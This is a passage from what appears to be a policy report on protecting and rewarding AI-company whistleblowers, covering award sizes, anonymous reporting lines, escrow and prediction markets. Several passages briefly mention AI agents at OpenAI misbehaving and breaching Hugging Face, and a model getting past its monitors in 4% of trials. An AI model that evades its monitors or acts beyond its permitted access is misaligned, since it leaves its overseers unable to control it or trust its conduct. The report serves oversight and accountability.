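| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of sales: €300 million | €30 million–€90 million |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses of AI | 7% of sales: €700 million | €70 million–€210 million |

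The SEC pays whistleblower awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. If New York copied that threshold, reporting a single first violation of the RAISE Act could never earn an award, because the penalty for a first violation cannot exceed $1 million.

The American awards are also small compared with an AI employee's shares. In 2025, $300,000 was about ten weeks of the average OpenAI employee's stock compensation. The engineer in the first section's example needed the award to add more than $400,000, so even a guaranteed $300,000 would not be enough. With the example's 5% chance of payment, the expected value of a $300,000 award is only $15,000. Cutting the chance that the company identifies and punishes the engineer from 10% to 5% would be worth $250,000.

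The maximum European fines are large enough to change the engineer's decision. With a fine that size, the smallest award for reporting a breach of the model rules would be €30 million, which at the same 5% chance is worth €1.5 million to the engineer. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the fine were a tenth as large, the award would be worth between €150,000 and €450,000, and the engineer would report only if it were near the top of that range.

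The size of the fine matters much more than the percentage the whistleblower receives. With a 5% chance of being paid, the engineer needs an award of more than $8 million. Even if the award were 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be about $27 million, nine times the largest the RAISE Act allows. European regulators could impose a fine of that size, but EU law has no programme for awarding whistleblowers a share.

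### Fixed sums or percentages

Legislators could avoid this problem by setting a fixed award, such as $2 million for proof of a serious violation. A potential whistleblower would know the amount in advance, and it wouldn't depend on how well the regulator negotiated a settlement. But the same award would mean far more to a contractor than to an early employee with $50 million in shares. Whistleblowers would also receive as much for reporting a minor breach as a dangerous one, unless the law set several award levels.

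Another objection from Beri and Baker is that an award should always be smaller than the penalty. If a violation costs a company $1 million and earns the whistleblower $2 million, the two can arrange the violation and split the $1 million profit. This seems unlikely at a famous developer, because the scandal would cost it far more than $1 million, but a small company with no reputation to lose might be tempted.

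If legislators follow this rule, they can't fix the problem of small fines by changing the award. An award of just under $1 million would persuade the engineer only if the chance of payment were above 40%. A guaranteed minimum plus a percentage would help staff with few shares, but people with a lot of equity would still need larger fines or better protection.

### Paying for dangers that break no law

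If a reported danger breaks no law, there is no fine from which to pay an award, but a government could still pay a fixed sum from other funds. It would need a test for which dangers qualify, and one option is the "substantial and specific" danger standard in S. 1792, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law has used this standard for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic to meet it.

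The reasonable-belief standard works better for protecting employees than for paying them. An employee who reasonably believes there is a danger can deserve to keep their job even if they turn out to be wrong. An office that paid on the same basis would pay for honest mistakes, and might receive many of them. If it paid only for real dangers, it would have to determine whether each reported danger existed.

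Companies would also object that the government was buying their secrets without suspecting them of anything. The objection has some legal force, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. Congress would need to widen that immunity before offering awards, or people who submitted reports could be sued.

Another solution is to make more dangerous conduct illegal. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system modelled on the approval of new aircraft. A developer would need a regulator's permission before training a very large model and would have to pass agreed tests before releasing it. Under this system, the company in LawAI's bioweapon example would probably have broken the law, either by failing a test or by hiding the result, so a percentage award could apply.

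This is a much bigger change than an award programme, and it would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for. *Certified Safe* lists among its main challenges the difficulty of writing a complete set of requirements and the risk that companies might use unapproved models internally, where outsiders couldn't see them. It recommends stronger whistleblower protection, and employees are best placed to report secret internal use.

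### Who judges a technical claim

Somebody has to decide whether a report is correct before anyone is paid. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) states that an agency with the power to act on reports is as important as whistleblower protections. Such an agency would struggle to hire people who can check claims about models, because AI companies can pay them far more than a government can.

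The office could hire outside evaluators instead. They have the expertise, but many depend on AI companies for access, as METR's investigation of OpenAI showed. A panel of academics would be more independent but slower, and its members might disagree.

It would be easier to pay for facts that emails and logs can confirm. An office could pay for proof that a company skipped a test it had promised, or that managers received a warning on a certain date and didn't pass it on. But an engineer who discovered a new danger at a company that had followed every rule would earn nothing.

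Another question is whether outside evaluators should be eligible. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the current protection bills for leaving out unpaid researchers and invited testers, and note that the SEC has paid outsiders for years. But companies may not give evaluators access if they can earn millions by reporting what they find. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors and others whose job is to find wrongdoing may not need the same reward. One compromise would be to protect evaluators fully but pay awards only to people who weren't hired to look for problems.

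### Who pays for the office

The chip bill would fund its programme entirely from fines. IAPS, a think tank that works on AI policy, expects in its *Issue Brief* that the programme will pay for itself by generating new penalties. This is plausible when a single case can bring in $200 million.

Fines under the American safety laws are too small to fund an enforcement office. Suppose an office with 30 employees costs $6 million a year and pays whistleblowers 30% of each fine. It keeps $700,000 of a $1 million fine, so it needs nine such fines a year to cover its costs. If the office deterred companies from breaking the law, it would run out of money.

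An office funded by fines also has a reason to prefer cases that bring in large fines over cases that involve serious risks. A yearly fee on large developers would avoid both problems, and would be tiny compared with what they spend on computing. But the companies would pay for an office that investigates them, as banks do in many countries, and they would probably lobby to keep the fee low. If the general budget funded the office, it would not depend on fines or fees, but legislators could cut its funding at any time.

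### Would staff wait for a problem to grow?

A percentage award can tempt insiders to wait, because a worse violation usually brings a larger fine. Suppose a report today would lead to a $2 million fine and a 20% award of $400,000. If the problem grew enough in a year to bring a $20 million fine, the award would be $4 million. The insider could lose the award if a colleague reported first or the company fixed the problem, but waiting would still pay more on average unless the chance of losing it was above 90%.

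The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, but in this example a reduction from 20% to 10% would still leave the patient insider with $2 million. A firm deadline would be more effective. The office could refuse to pay anyone who reported more than, say, 90 days after understanding the problem, though it would often struggle to prove when that was. The deadline would also exclude people who spent those months trying to get their managers to act.

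At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. This is only weak evidence that awards wouldn't lead people to delay, since very few of these whistleblowers stood to gain a larger award by waiting. A fixed award removes the temptation to wait because it doesn't grow with the harm. The low maximum fines in the American laws have nearly the same effect, which may be their only advantage for an award programme.

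### Protection without payment

Most bills about AI whistleblowers do not offer awards. S. 1792 offers remedies to people who suffer retaliation, such as getting their job back, but doesn't pay for information. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress had not released the final text of that bill by 4 December.

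A remedy for retaliation and an award help in different circumstances. An employee whose company never finds out about the report doesn't need a remedy. An employee fired for reporting a danger that breaks no law could win a remedy under S. 1792 but would have no claim to a share of a fine.

Protection against retaliation can be worth a lot if it covers shares. If a new law gave the engineer in the first section an even chance of recovering the full $5 million after a dismissal, the expected cost of retaliation would fall from $500,000 to $250,000. An award with a 5% chance of payment would have to be $5 million to make up the same $250,000, and that would require a fine of at least $16.7 million.

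But Sayidali and colleagues think a judge could leave out the shares as too speculative, since the company is private. If the engineer had an even chance of recovering only the $1 million in lost pay and prospects, the protection would be worth $50,000.

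## Anonymous reporting lines in companies and at regulators

An anonymous reporting line is meant to keep a company from finding out who reported it, whereas a remedy for retaliation helps only after the company has found out. Listed American companies have had to offer such a line for accounting concerns since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, so there is much more evidence about lines in other industries than about lines at AI developers.

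### Do more reports mean more problems?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports sent to more than 1,000 listed American companies. They could see the type of problem in each report and how the company handled it, but not the report's text.

About 55% of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 16% concerned business integrity, 12% the misuse of company property and 8% workplace safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the one subject for which the law requires a reporting line. The share of accounting reports fell after 2010, when Dodd-Frank introduced awards for giving such information to the SEC.

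Companies that received more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for both. In a summary of an earlier draft, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two researchers wrote that a company whose line was one standard deviation busier than average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less to settle them. They found no sign that a busy internal line led to more reports to regulators.

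This can happen because the number of reports depends on how willing staff are to report problems, as well as on how many problems there are. Suppose one company has 50 problems and its staff report 30 of them, while another has 100 problems and its staff report 10. The second company appears to have fewer problems, but its managers don't know about 90 of them, and some of those will end in court.

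The study can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Good managers might both encourage staff to speak up and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Companies with signs of manipulated earnings in their accounts, or with weaker governance, used their lines less, as one would expect if use of the line partly reflects how well a company is run.

### Testing whether anyone answers

A company's reporting line can exist on paper but not work. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent nearly 250 large American companies four staged inquiries each about possible bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. He also tried the phone numbers and web addresses the companies gave for their lines.

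About 20% of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a web link to the wrong page or an email address that bounced. About 10% did not respond in time, which was two weeks for most inquiries. Most of the lines worked, and Soltes concluded that companies ignore reports less often than sceptics claim.

The answers companies give aren't always good, though. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member who might later vote on the company's planning applications wanted to use its car park for his child's school. According to an earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking for more details, and about half of them said yes and half said no.

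The draft also found that 13% of the companies discouraged people from staying anonymous, for example by warning that an anonymous report might be impossible to investigate. One company's "anonymous" email line accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offered to take his anonymous report.

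Some compliance professionals disliked the experiment. In Compliance Week's *When academic studies and hoax hotline claims go off the rails*, the lawyer Susan Muck complained that fabricated tips send investigators looking for problems that don't exist. Soltes replied that he had asked hypothetical questions and accused nobody. His experiment could therefore test whether companies reply to a question, but not whether they investigate an accusation against a senior manager.

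A company can answer every call to its reporting line and still fail to investigate the reports properly. Soltes cites an audit manager at the security company ADT, who found that more than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft. The theft cost ADT more than $100,000, and the manager thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if someone had properly investigated the first call.

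### What anonymity costs an investigator

The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, which sells reporting lines and so has a commercial interest in showing that they work. NAVEX also supplied Stubben and Welch's data. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025.

The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees. Across organisations, the median substantiation rate was 44% and the median share of anonymous reports was 55%. The anonymous share of all reports is probably lower, because large organisations receive many of the reports and tend to have a lower anonymous share. Weighting NAVEX's anonymous shares for 24 types of report by how common each type is gives about 28%.

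At a typical AI developer with 4,000 employees, 1.65 reports per 100 employees would be 66 reports a year. If the mix were the same as in Stubben and Welch's data, about 36 would concern personnel matters. The total would therefore be a very poor measure of how many people had reported a dangerous model.

Investigators confirmed 50% of named reports at the median organisation, but only 34% of anonymous ones. Some people may be more careless, or more willing to lie, when nobody knows who they are. But people also report different things anonymously. People withheld their names in 40% of discrimination reports, which are hard to prove, and in only 8% of reports about data privacy. Investigators confirmed 32% of the discrimination reports and 74% of the privacy reports, so some of the gap would remain even if anonymous reporters were as honest and careful as named ones.

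The gap may also be wider than it looks, because NAVEX's substantiation rates leave out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose investigators receive 100 anonymous reports, close 30 for that reason, confirm 24 and reject 46. The substantiation rate is 24 out of 70, or 34%, although they confirmed only 24% of the reports they received.

Follow-up questions could rescue some of those 30. On many lines, an anonymous reporter gets a case number and a PIN, and can log in later to read and answer questions. An engineer might write that the company cut short a sabotage test on its latest model. If the company tested 12 versions of that model, the investigator needs to ask which one. But at the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters ever came back, so most would never see the question.

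Anonymous reports can still have serious consequences. McGraw Hill's *Whistleblower Hotlines Become Big Business in Corporate America* (2025) describes how an anonymous tip led to the removal of Nestlé's chief executive in 2025. Nestlé's staff made more than 3,000 reports in one year. The company substantiated about 20% of them, and more than 100 employees left as a result.

### The internal line that SB 53 requires

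The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. An employee whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can use it if they believe in good faith that their information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

The company then has two duties to keep people informed:

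- It must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response.
- It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

The monthly update gives reporters a reason to log in again, which might raise the share who do so above NAVEX's 31%. Reporters can also learn from it that the company has done nothing, and then decide whether to go to the state. The quarterly rule makes it harder for a manager to suppress a report, because directors who have read it can't later claim they weren't told.

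Neither deadline is short enough for an emergency. About six weeks passed between the first signs of trouble at OpenAI in late May 2026 and its agents' breach of Hugging Face. A report made in late May, just after the directors' quarterly briefing, might not have reached them until late August. The investigation might have finished before the breach, since NAVEX's median time to close a case is 28 days. But the median for bribery, a more complicated subject, is 68 days, which would have been too long.

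LawAI points out that the law doesn't define a "reasonable" process. A company could assign the process to its own lawyers, who have a duty to the company and not to the reporter, or to an executive whom a report might accuse. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the line independently of executives and the legal team, and that staff be able to report directly to the board.

The good-faith standard applies to using the line, but protection from retaliation under SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe". LawAI explains that someone could therefore use the line as the law intends, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 because their evidence was too weak.

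It is also unclear who can use the line. LawAI thinks other employees would probably have legal protection if they used it to report a violation of law, but the company may not give them access. The duty to have a line applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests.

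### California's own channels

An insider who doesn't trust the company can call the whistleblower hotline run by California's Attorney General, which existed before SB 53. The Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate agency for review. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not guaranteeing anonymity or confidentiality in reports to the state, but the older hotline law requires staff to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

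California's Office of Emergency Services runs a separate portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The form asks for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model used internally. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

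This division could confuse insiders. The emergency office receives incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a place to report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. The law does list any "federal authority", but doesn't define the term. LawAI doubts that it covers members of Congress, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also finds it unclear which authorities count.

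The state may not be able to do much with a report either. LawAI writes that the emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law. Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommended in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* a secure government hotline or office dedicated to AI disclosures, with set procedures for passing information to people who can act on it. They argued that companies would benefit too, since officials trained to handle trade secrets are less likely to let those secrets reach a competitor.

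The public will learn little about individual reports. The Attorney General and the emergency office may pass them to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but even those copies may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, and the emergency office must publish one of incidents. Until then, there are no official figures on how many people have used either channel or what came of their reports.

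### The EU AI Office's tool

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. On 24 November 2025 it opened an online tool where people with a professional link to a model provider can report suspected breaches of the Act. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents in any format.

Reporters don't have to give a name. The tool encrypts their messages and gives them a secure inbox, where the AI Office can ask questions and post updates. An investigator who doesn't know which of 12 tests a report is about can ask, but the reporter has to log in again to answer. If a reporter opens the tool on a work laptop, their employer may still be able to see that they visited the site, even if it can't read what they wrote.

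The tool takes only reports of breaches, but some dangers count as breaches because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. So the release in LawAI's bioweapon example could well breach the Act if the company offered the model in Europe.

Whistleblower protection for reports about the Act began only in August 2026, so anonymity was the main protection the tool could offer for its first eight months. Ganz and Koch advised on the tool, which they describe as the world's first to specialise in AI. They also point out that the EU Whistleblower Directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, which helps counter the expectation that nobody will act.

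It is unclear how many reports the tool has received or whether any led to a case. The table compares the tool with the Californian lines.

| Line | Who checks the report | What the reporter hears | Results for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's internal line under SB 53 | The company | An update every month | None required |
| California Attorney General's hotline | The agency that receives the referral | SB 53 requires no update | Yearly summary from 2027 |
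| California emergency office's portal | The office, if it chooses to review a report from the public | SB 53 requires no update | Yearly summary from 2027 |
| EU AI Office's tool | The AI Office | Questions and updates through the inbox | Unclear |

### What the companies publish about their lines

SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish the rules of their internal line. AIWI has been campaigning for developers to publish them. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates how open each company is on three levels. At level 0, a company says it has a policy and perhaps gives a contact address. At level 1, it publishes the whole policy, including who can report, who investigates, how long investigations take and what protection reporters get. At level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, what the company did about them and how many reporters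 later left.

| Company | Level 0: says it has a policy | Level 1: policy is public | Level 2: results are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | No |

AIWI's ratings are undated, so a company may have published more since. They also measure only openness. OpenAI scores highest because outsiders can read its policy, which it published after the scandal over its exit agreements. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's line is better or worse than OpenAI's.

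They also cannot compare the details that matter most to an insider, such as whether reports go to the board or to a manager, or whether the company promises not to look for the sender. OpenAI's policy at least shows staff that they may report to an outside authority without telling the company first. At the other four companies, a job applicant would have to accept an offer before finding out.

AIWI argues that a company loses nothing by publishing its whistleblowing policy, since the policy contains no trade secrets. Results are more sensitive, but companies in other industries publish them. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

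Staff may not know the rules even when they have access to them. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their company's system. One said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. Another expected that using the official line would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and those who talk to a whistleblower support group may be unusually distrustful. But fear of reprisal can keep people from using a line even if it is unfounded.

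Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are listed companies, so Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to accept anonymous reports about accounting. A warning about a model sent through a line set up for those reports may go to someone who understands accounting but has never seen a safety evaluation.

### Advice before reporting

Many insiders need to talk to someone before they decide whether to report. According to Ganz and Koch, AIWI offers them a list of specialist lawyers and financial supporters, some of whom work for free, as well as grants towards legal defence and published guidance on digital privacy.

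AIWI's Third Opinion service is for insiders who aren't sure whether a finding is dangerous. The insider asks a question anonymously on a secure platform, and AIWI and the insider jointly choose independent experts to answer it. The question should not reveal confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask how worrying it would be if a model got past its monitors in 4% of trials, without naming the model or the company.

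Asking experts first could filter out some honest mistakes before they reach a regulator. If the experts reply that 4% is normal for that kind of test, the engineer can drop the matter, and nobody has to investigate. But the experts might need to know how the monitors work, and an engineer who can't tell them may get only a vague answer. If only one company uses that kind of monitor, even a careful question could identify it.

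An adviser also can't inspect a company or give it orders. Only a lawyer can offer legal privilege, so an insider who tells a secret to any other adviser could be breaching a confidentiality agreement.

### Holding a report until someone else comes forward

An insider may be willing to report something only if someone else has reported it too. An escrow system keeps a report sealed until another person reports the same thing, then releases both. Ayres and Unkovic proposed such systems in *Information Escrows* (2012). Callisto, an American nonprofit, built one that matches survivors of sexual assault who have named the same perpetrator. Psst, a nonprofit that supports technology workers, lets insiders deposit information in a digital safe, and its lawyers can look for others with similar concerns.

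In a hypothetical example, an engineer is on a team of five people who all know that their company skipped a safety test. As in the first section's example, the engineer would lose $5 million if punished, and places a value of $200,000 on getting the matter to someone who will act. Reporting takes effort worth $20,000, and there is no award. All these figures are invented.

| | One report, sent alone | Two reports, released together |
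|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone acts | 50% | 90% |
| Moral value of reporting | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Chance that the company identifies and punishes the engineer | 4% | 2% |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Value minus expected loss | −$100,000 | +$80,000 |

Two reports are harder to dismiss as one person's grudge, and punishing two people would look much worse for the company than punishing one. An engineer who would be reporting alone expects to end up $120,000 worse off, counting the effort of reporting, and so stays silent.

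With escrow, the engineer spends the $20,000 of effort up front, but the report stays sealed and the company learns nothing unless someone else comes forward. If someone does, the engineer gains $80,000 before subtracting the effort, so depositing the report is worthwhile if the chance of a match is above 25%.

If each of the other four has a 20% chance of making a deposit, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 59%, so the engineer should deposit the report. But if only one other person knows about the skipped test, the chance falls to 20%, and the engineer should stay silent. Escrow therefore works worst for the secrets that the fewest people know. It also depends on trust in colleagues, because nobody makes a deposit if everyone expects the others to do nothing, even if they are all worried.

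The 2% could be too optimistic. If managers punish one of the five at random, they are twice as likely to punish a reporter when there are two reporters as when there is one. Escrow lowers the risk only if a second report makes managers less willing to punish anyone, or if an authority is already watching.

Matching reports about AI is also harder than matching reports of assault. An operator can match survivors' reports by the name of the person they accuse, but two engineers may describe the same flaw in different words, so someone has to read the reports or the engineers have to tag them with details such as the model and the date. A suspicious company could also deposit a fake report to see whether it matches a real one. To guard against this, the operator can have a lawyer speak to each person separately before releasing anything.

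A report in escrow protects nobody until the operator releases it. If one engineer had deposited a warning about OpenAI's message board in late May and no colleague had done the same, it would still have been sealed when the agents reached Hugging Face. An operator could let depositors set a date after which it releases the report anyway, but an engineer whose report was released that way would be reporting alone. It isn't publicly known whether escrow has ever revealed a danger at an AI developer.

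### How a company can identify an anonymous reporter

An anonymous report can still contain clues to who wrote it. Suppose a company with 4,000 employees receives an anonymous report about a safety evaluation that 40 of them worked on. Those 40 are the likely suspects. If the report mentions something from a meeting that only ten of them attended, the list is down to ten. And if one of those ten complained openly about the same problem a month earlier, the managers will think they know who wrote it.

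LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify people who use the internal reporting lines under SB 53, especially if the lines are open only to covered employees. The law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them.

Writing style can also help identify an anonymous reporter. Software can compare a report's spelling, punctuation and use of common words with text by known authors, and an employer often has years of messages from its staff. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) picked the right author out of 100,000 bloggers more than 20% of the time. A short report contains less text to analyze than a set of blog posts, but a company also has far fewer candidates to consider.

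The author of an anonymous report is much easier to identify when there are few candidates. Suppose a program correctly flags the author 90% of the time and wrongly flags anyone else 5% of the time. If the company runs it on all 4,000 employees, it will flag about 200 innocent people, and a flagged person has less than a half percent chance of being the author. If the company runs it only on the ten people from the meeting, a flagged person has about a 67% chance of being the author. A manager who wants to get rid of someone may find that sufficient, even though it isn't proof.

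An insider can ask a language model to rewrite a report in a neutral style. But if the insider uses the employer's model on a work account, the company may keep a copy of both versions.

Access logs can reveal more about who sent a report than its text does. They may show who opened the document that the report describes, who downloaded it the evening before the report arrived, and whose laptop visited the reporting page. An outside host can keep the record of visits from the company, at least if people report from their own devices. Soltes found that more than 90% of the companies in his study used an outside provider.

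Follow-up questions make an anonymous reporter easier to identify. An investigator may need to ask "How do you know?" to check a claim, but the answer "I was in the room" could cut the number of possible reporters from 40 to ten. Anonymous reporters therefore have a good reason not to return to the reporting line, which may partly explain why so few do. One solution is for an outside investigator to hear the answer and tell the company only whether the claim is true.

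Managers can also guess wrong about who made an anonymous report and punish someone who didn't. That person may have no claim if the law protects only people who reported something. Ganz and Koch want legislation to protect anyone the company perceives as a whistleblower.

### Publishing results without exposing anyone

None of the five AI developers in the table publishes what its line has achieved, so outsiders can't tell whether these lines have prevented anything. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024. Someone could have used it when a team there saw an agent misbehaving in May 2026, but there is no public information on whether anyone did.

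Useful figures would include the number of reports about model safety, counted separately from personnel complaints, and the share that investigators confirmed, rejected or could not resolve. Other useful figures would be how long cases took, how many people who reported still worked at the company a year later, and the share of a random sample of staff who say they would trust the line.

Safety reports may be so rare that publishing details about them could expose the people who sent them. If a company announces that it received one report about a model evaluation last year and confirmed it, the evaluation team will start wondering who sent it. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, but with only three reports in a year, that might leave almost nothing to publish.

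Companies could reduce the risk by publishing combined figures for several years, or by giving a range such as "one to five". An independent auditor could read the full case files and publish a judgement on whether the company had investigated the reports properly. Staff could then tell whether the line was worth using, without learning who had used it.

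## Prediction markets on AI companies

An anonymous report has to describe something, and the description can reveal who wrote it. An insider can trade on a prediction market without describing anything, because they only choose a contract and an amount. Everyone else sees the price change.

### How a trade moves a price

On most exchanges, an insider can buy a contract only if someone will sell it. Few people follow obscure questions, and those who do may not want to bet against a stranger who seems to know something. *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, by the economist Robin Hanson, addresses this thin market problem. Its solution amounts to a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone, using a sponsor's money.

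Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, analyses the best-known version. If a trader moves the price from p to r, the trader's profit is

b × ln(r/p) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. With a larger b, traders have to spend more to move the price and can win more by doing so.

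Suppose b is $1,000 and a contract pays $1 if a company announces a serious security breach by June. The price is 10 cents, but an insider rightly believes the chance is 60%. The insider buys 2,603 contracts, which raises the price to 60 cents. The contracts cost $811 in total, or about 31 cents each. The insider makes $1,792 if the company announces a breach and loses the $811 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 60% of $1,792 minus 40% of $811, or about $750.

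The insider stops at 60 cents because any further contract would cost more than they think it is worth. The rule therefore rewards traders for moving the price to match the probability they believe is right. It also discourages false reports by making them lose money. If the true chance was 10%, a trader who pushed the price to 60% would lose about $550 on average, whether they lied or made an honest mistake.

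When the price rises from 10% to 60%, observers don't learn what happened, which model was involved or whether a document exists, and they can't tell an informed trader from a reckless one. A reporter might still ask the company about it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a sharp, visible price movement can turn privileged information into a signal that many people act on at once.

### Markets inside companies

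Some companies have run prediction markets for their own staff. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied them at Google, Ford and a third firm, identified in a 2013 draft as Koch Industries. Employees bet on outcomes such as sales, launch dates and demand for product features.

The markets had few traders and weak incentives, but they beat the companies' expert forecasters. They cut the mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and result, by up to 25%. A 25% reduction makes the typical error about 13% smaller, which is a useful but modest improvement.

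*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google's traders were too optimistic, especially new employees, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's shares were rising. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to trade alike. These biases generally shrank as traders gained experience, but optimism could be a serious problem in a market about hidden dangers, because staff whose wealth depends on the company's shares may not want to believe bad news. Matching bets from people who sit together may also reflect a single conversation.

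Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) summarised the study favourably. According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), Hanson objected in the comments that whether the markets worked depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued them.

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, were more confident that companies fail to adopt internal prediction markets than they were about why. They suspected that good questions are hard to write and that the markets can disrupt relations at work. For example, a manager who has promised to finish a project by March may resent a market that puts the chance at 20%. Companies have not given up on the idea entirely, since Google later started a new internal market.

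An AI developer could ask its staff to bet on whether a new model will pass its sabotage tests. Managers might learn from the price about a problem that nobody wanted to raise in a meeting. The market would also leave a record that staff had expected a failure, which could be used against the developer in a lawsuit if managers released the model anyway.

### Bets on OpenAI and Google

Outsiders and insiders can also trade on public exchanges, the best known being Polymarket and Kalshi. In early 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for such trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI confirmed that its policies forbid this, but didn't publish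 the employee's name or trades.

Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each account, or wallet, has bought, but not who owns it. The data company Unusual Whales flagged as suspicious 77 positions in 60 wallets on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet $309,486 in total on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new wallet bet that he would return. It made over $16,000 and never traded again.

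It isn't known whether the dismissed employee made any of these trades. Some of the traders may have been outsiders who guessed well or copied others. The cluster of 13 wallets is harder to explain that way, but one person could have opened all of them.

In a second case, US authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, in May 2026. He allegedly used confidential information to bet on what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026).

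All these trades concerned product launches, an executive's job or search rankings. If insiders made them, the trades gave the public a little advance notice of news that was coming anyway. None of them is known to have revealed a danger at an AI developer.

### How common is informed trading?

In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened over 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for bets that were unusually large, well timed, profitable and one-sided. They flagged 210,718 pairs of a wallet and a market, which won 69.9% of the time and earned about $143 million more than expected. The OpenAI browser launch is one of their examples.

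Profitability was one of the criteria for flagging bets, so the flagged bets would have won more often than average even if everyone had been guessing. Mitts and Ofir tested the result against random chance and found it far too strong to be luck, but they can't say what any particular trader knew. In an interview, Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts counts the detailed election models that some traders built as nonpublic information, although building one takes skill and doesn't breach anyone's confidence.

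Another study, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), gives a much smaller number of suspects. Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and identified 1,950, or roughly one in 900, that may have traded on nonpublic information. They also found that about 3% of accounts accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the researchers writes that a day before companies announced their earnings, markets forecast the outcome correctly 78% of the time, compared with 62% for analysts.

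These markets can therefore reveal corporate information even without large sums at stake. *ForesightFlow* (2026) collected eight publicly documented cases of suspected informed trading, in markets with total trading of $148,000 to $2.57 billion, and found that the cases weren't concentrated in the largest markets. But *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date. Insiders seem to profit mainly when a scheduled event will soon prove them right, and there is no scheduled event that would reveal a hidden danger.

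### The law on trading with inside information

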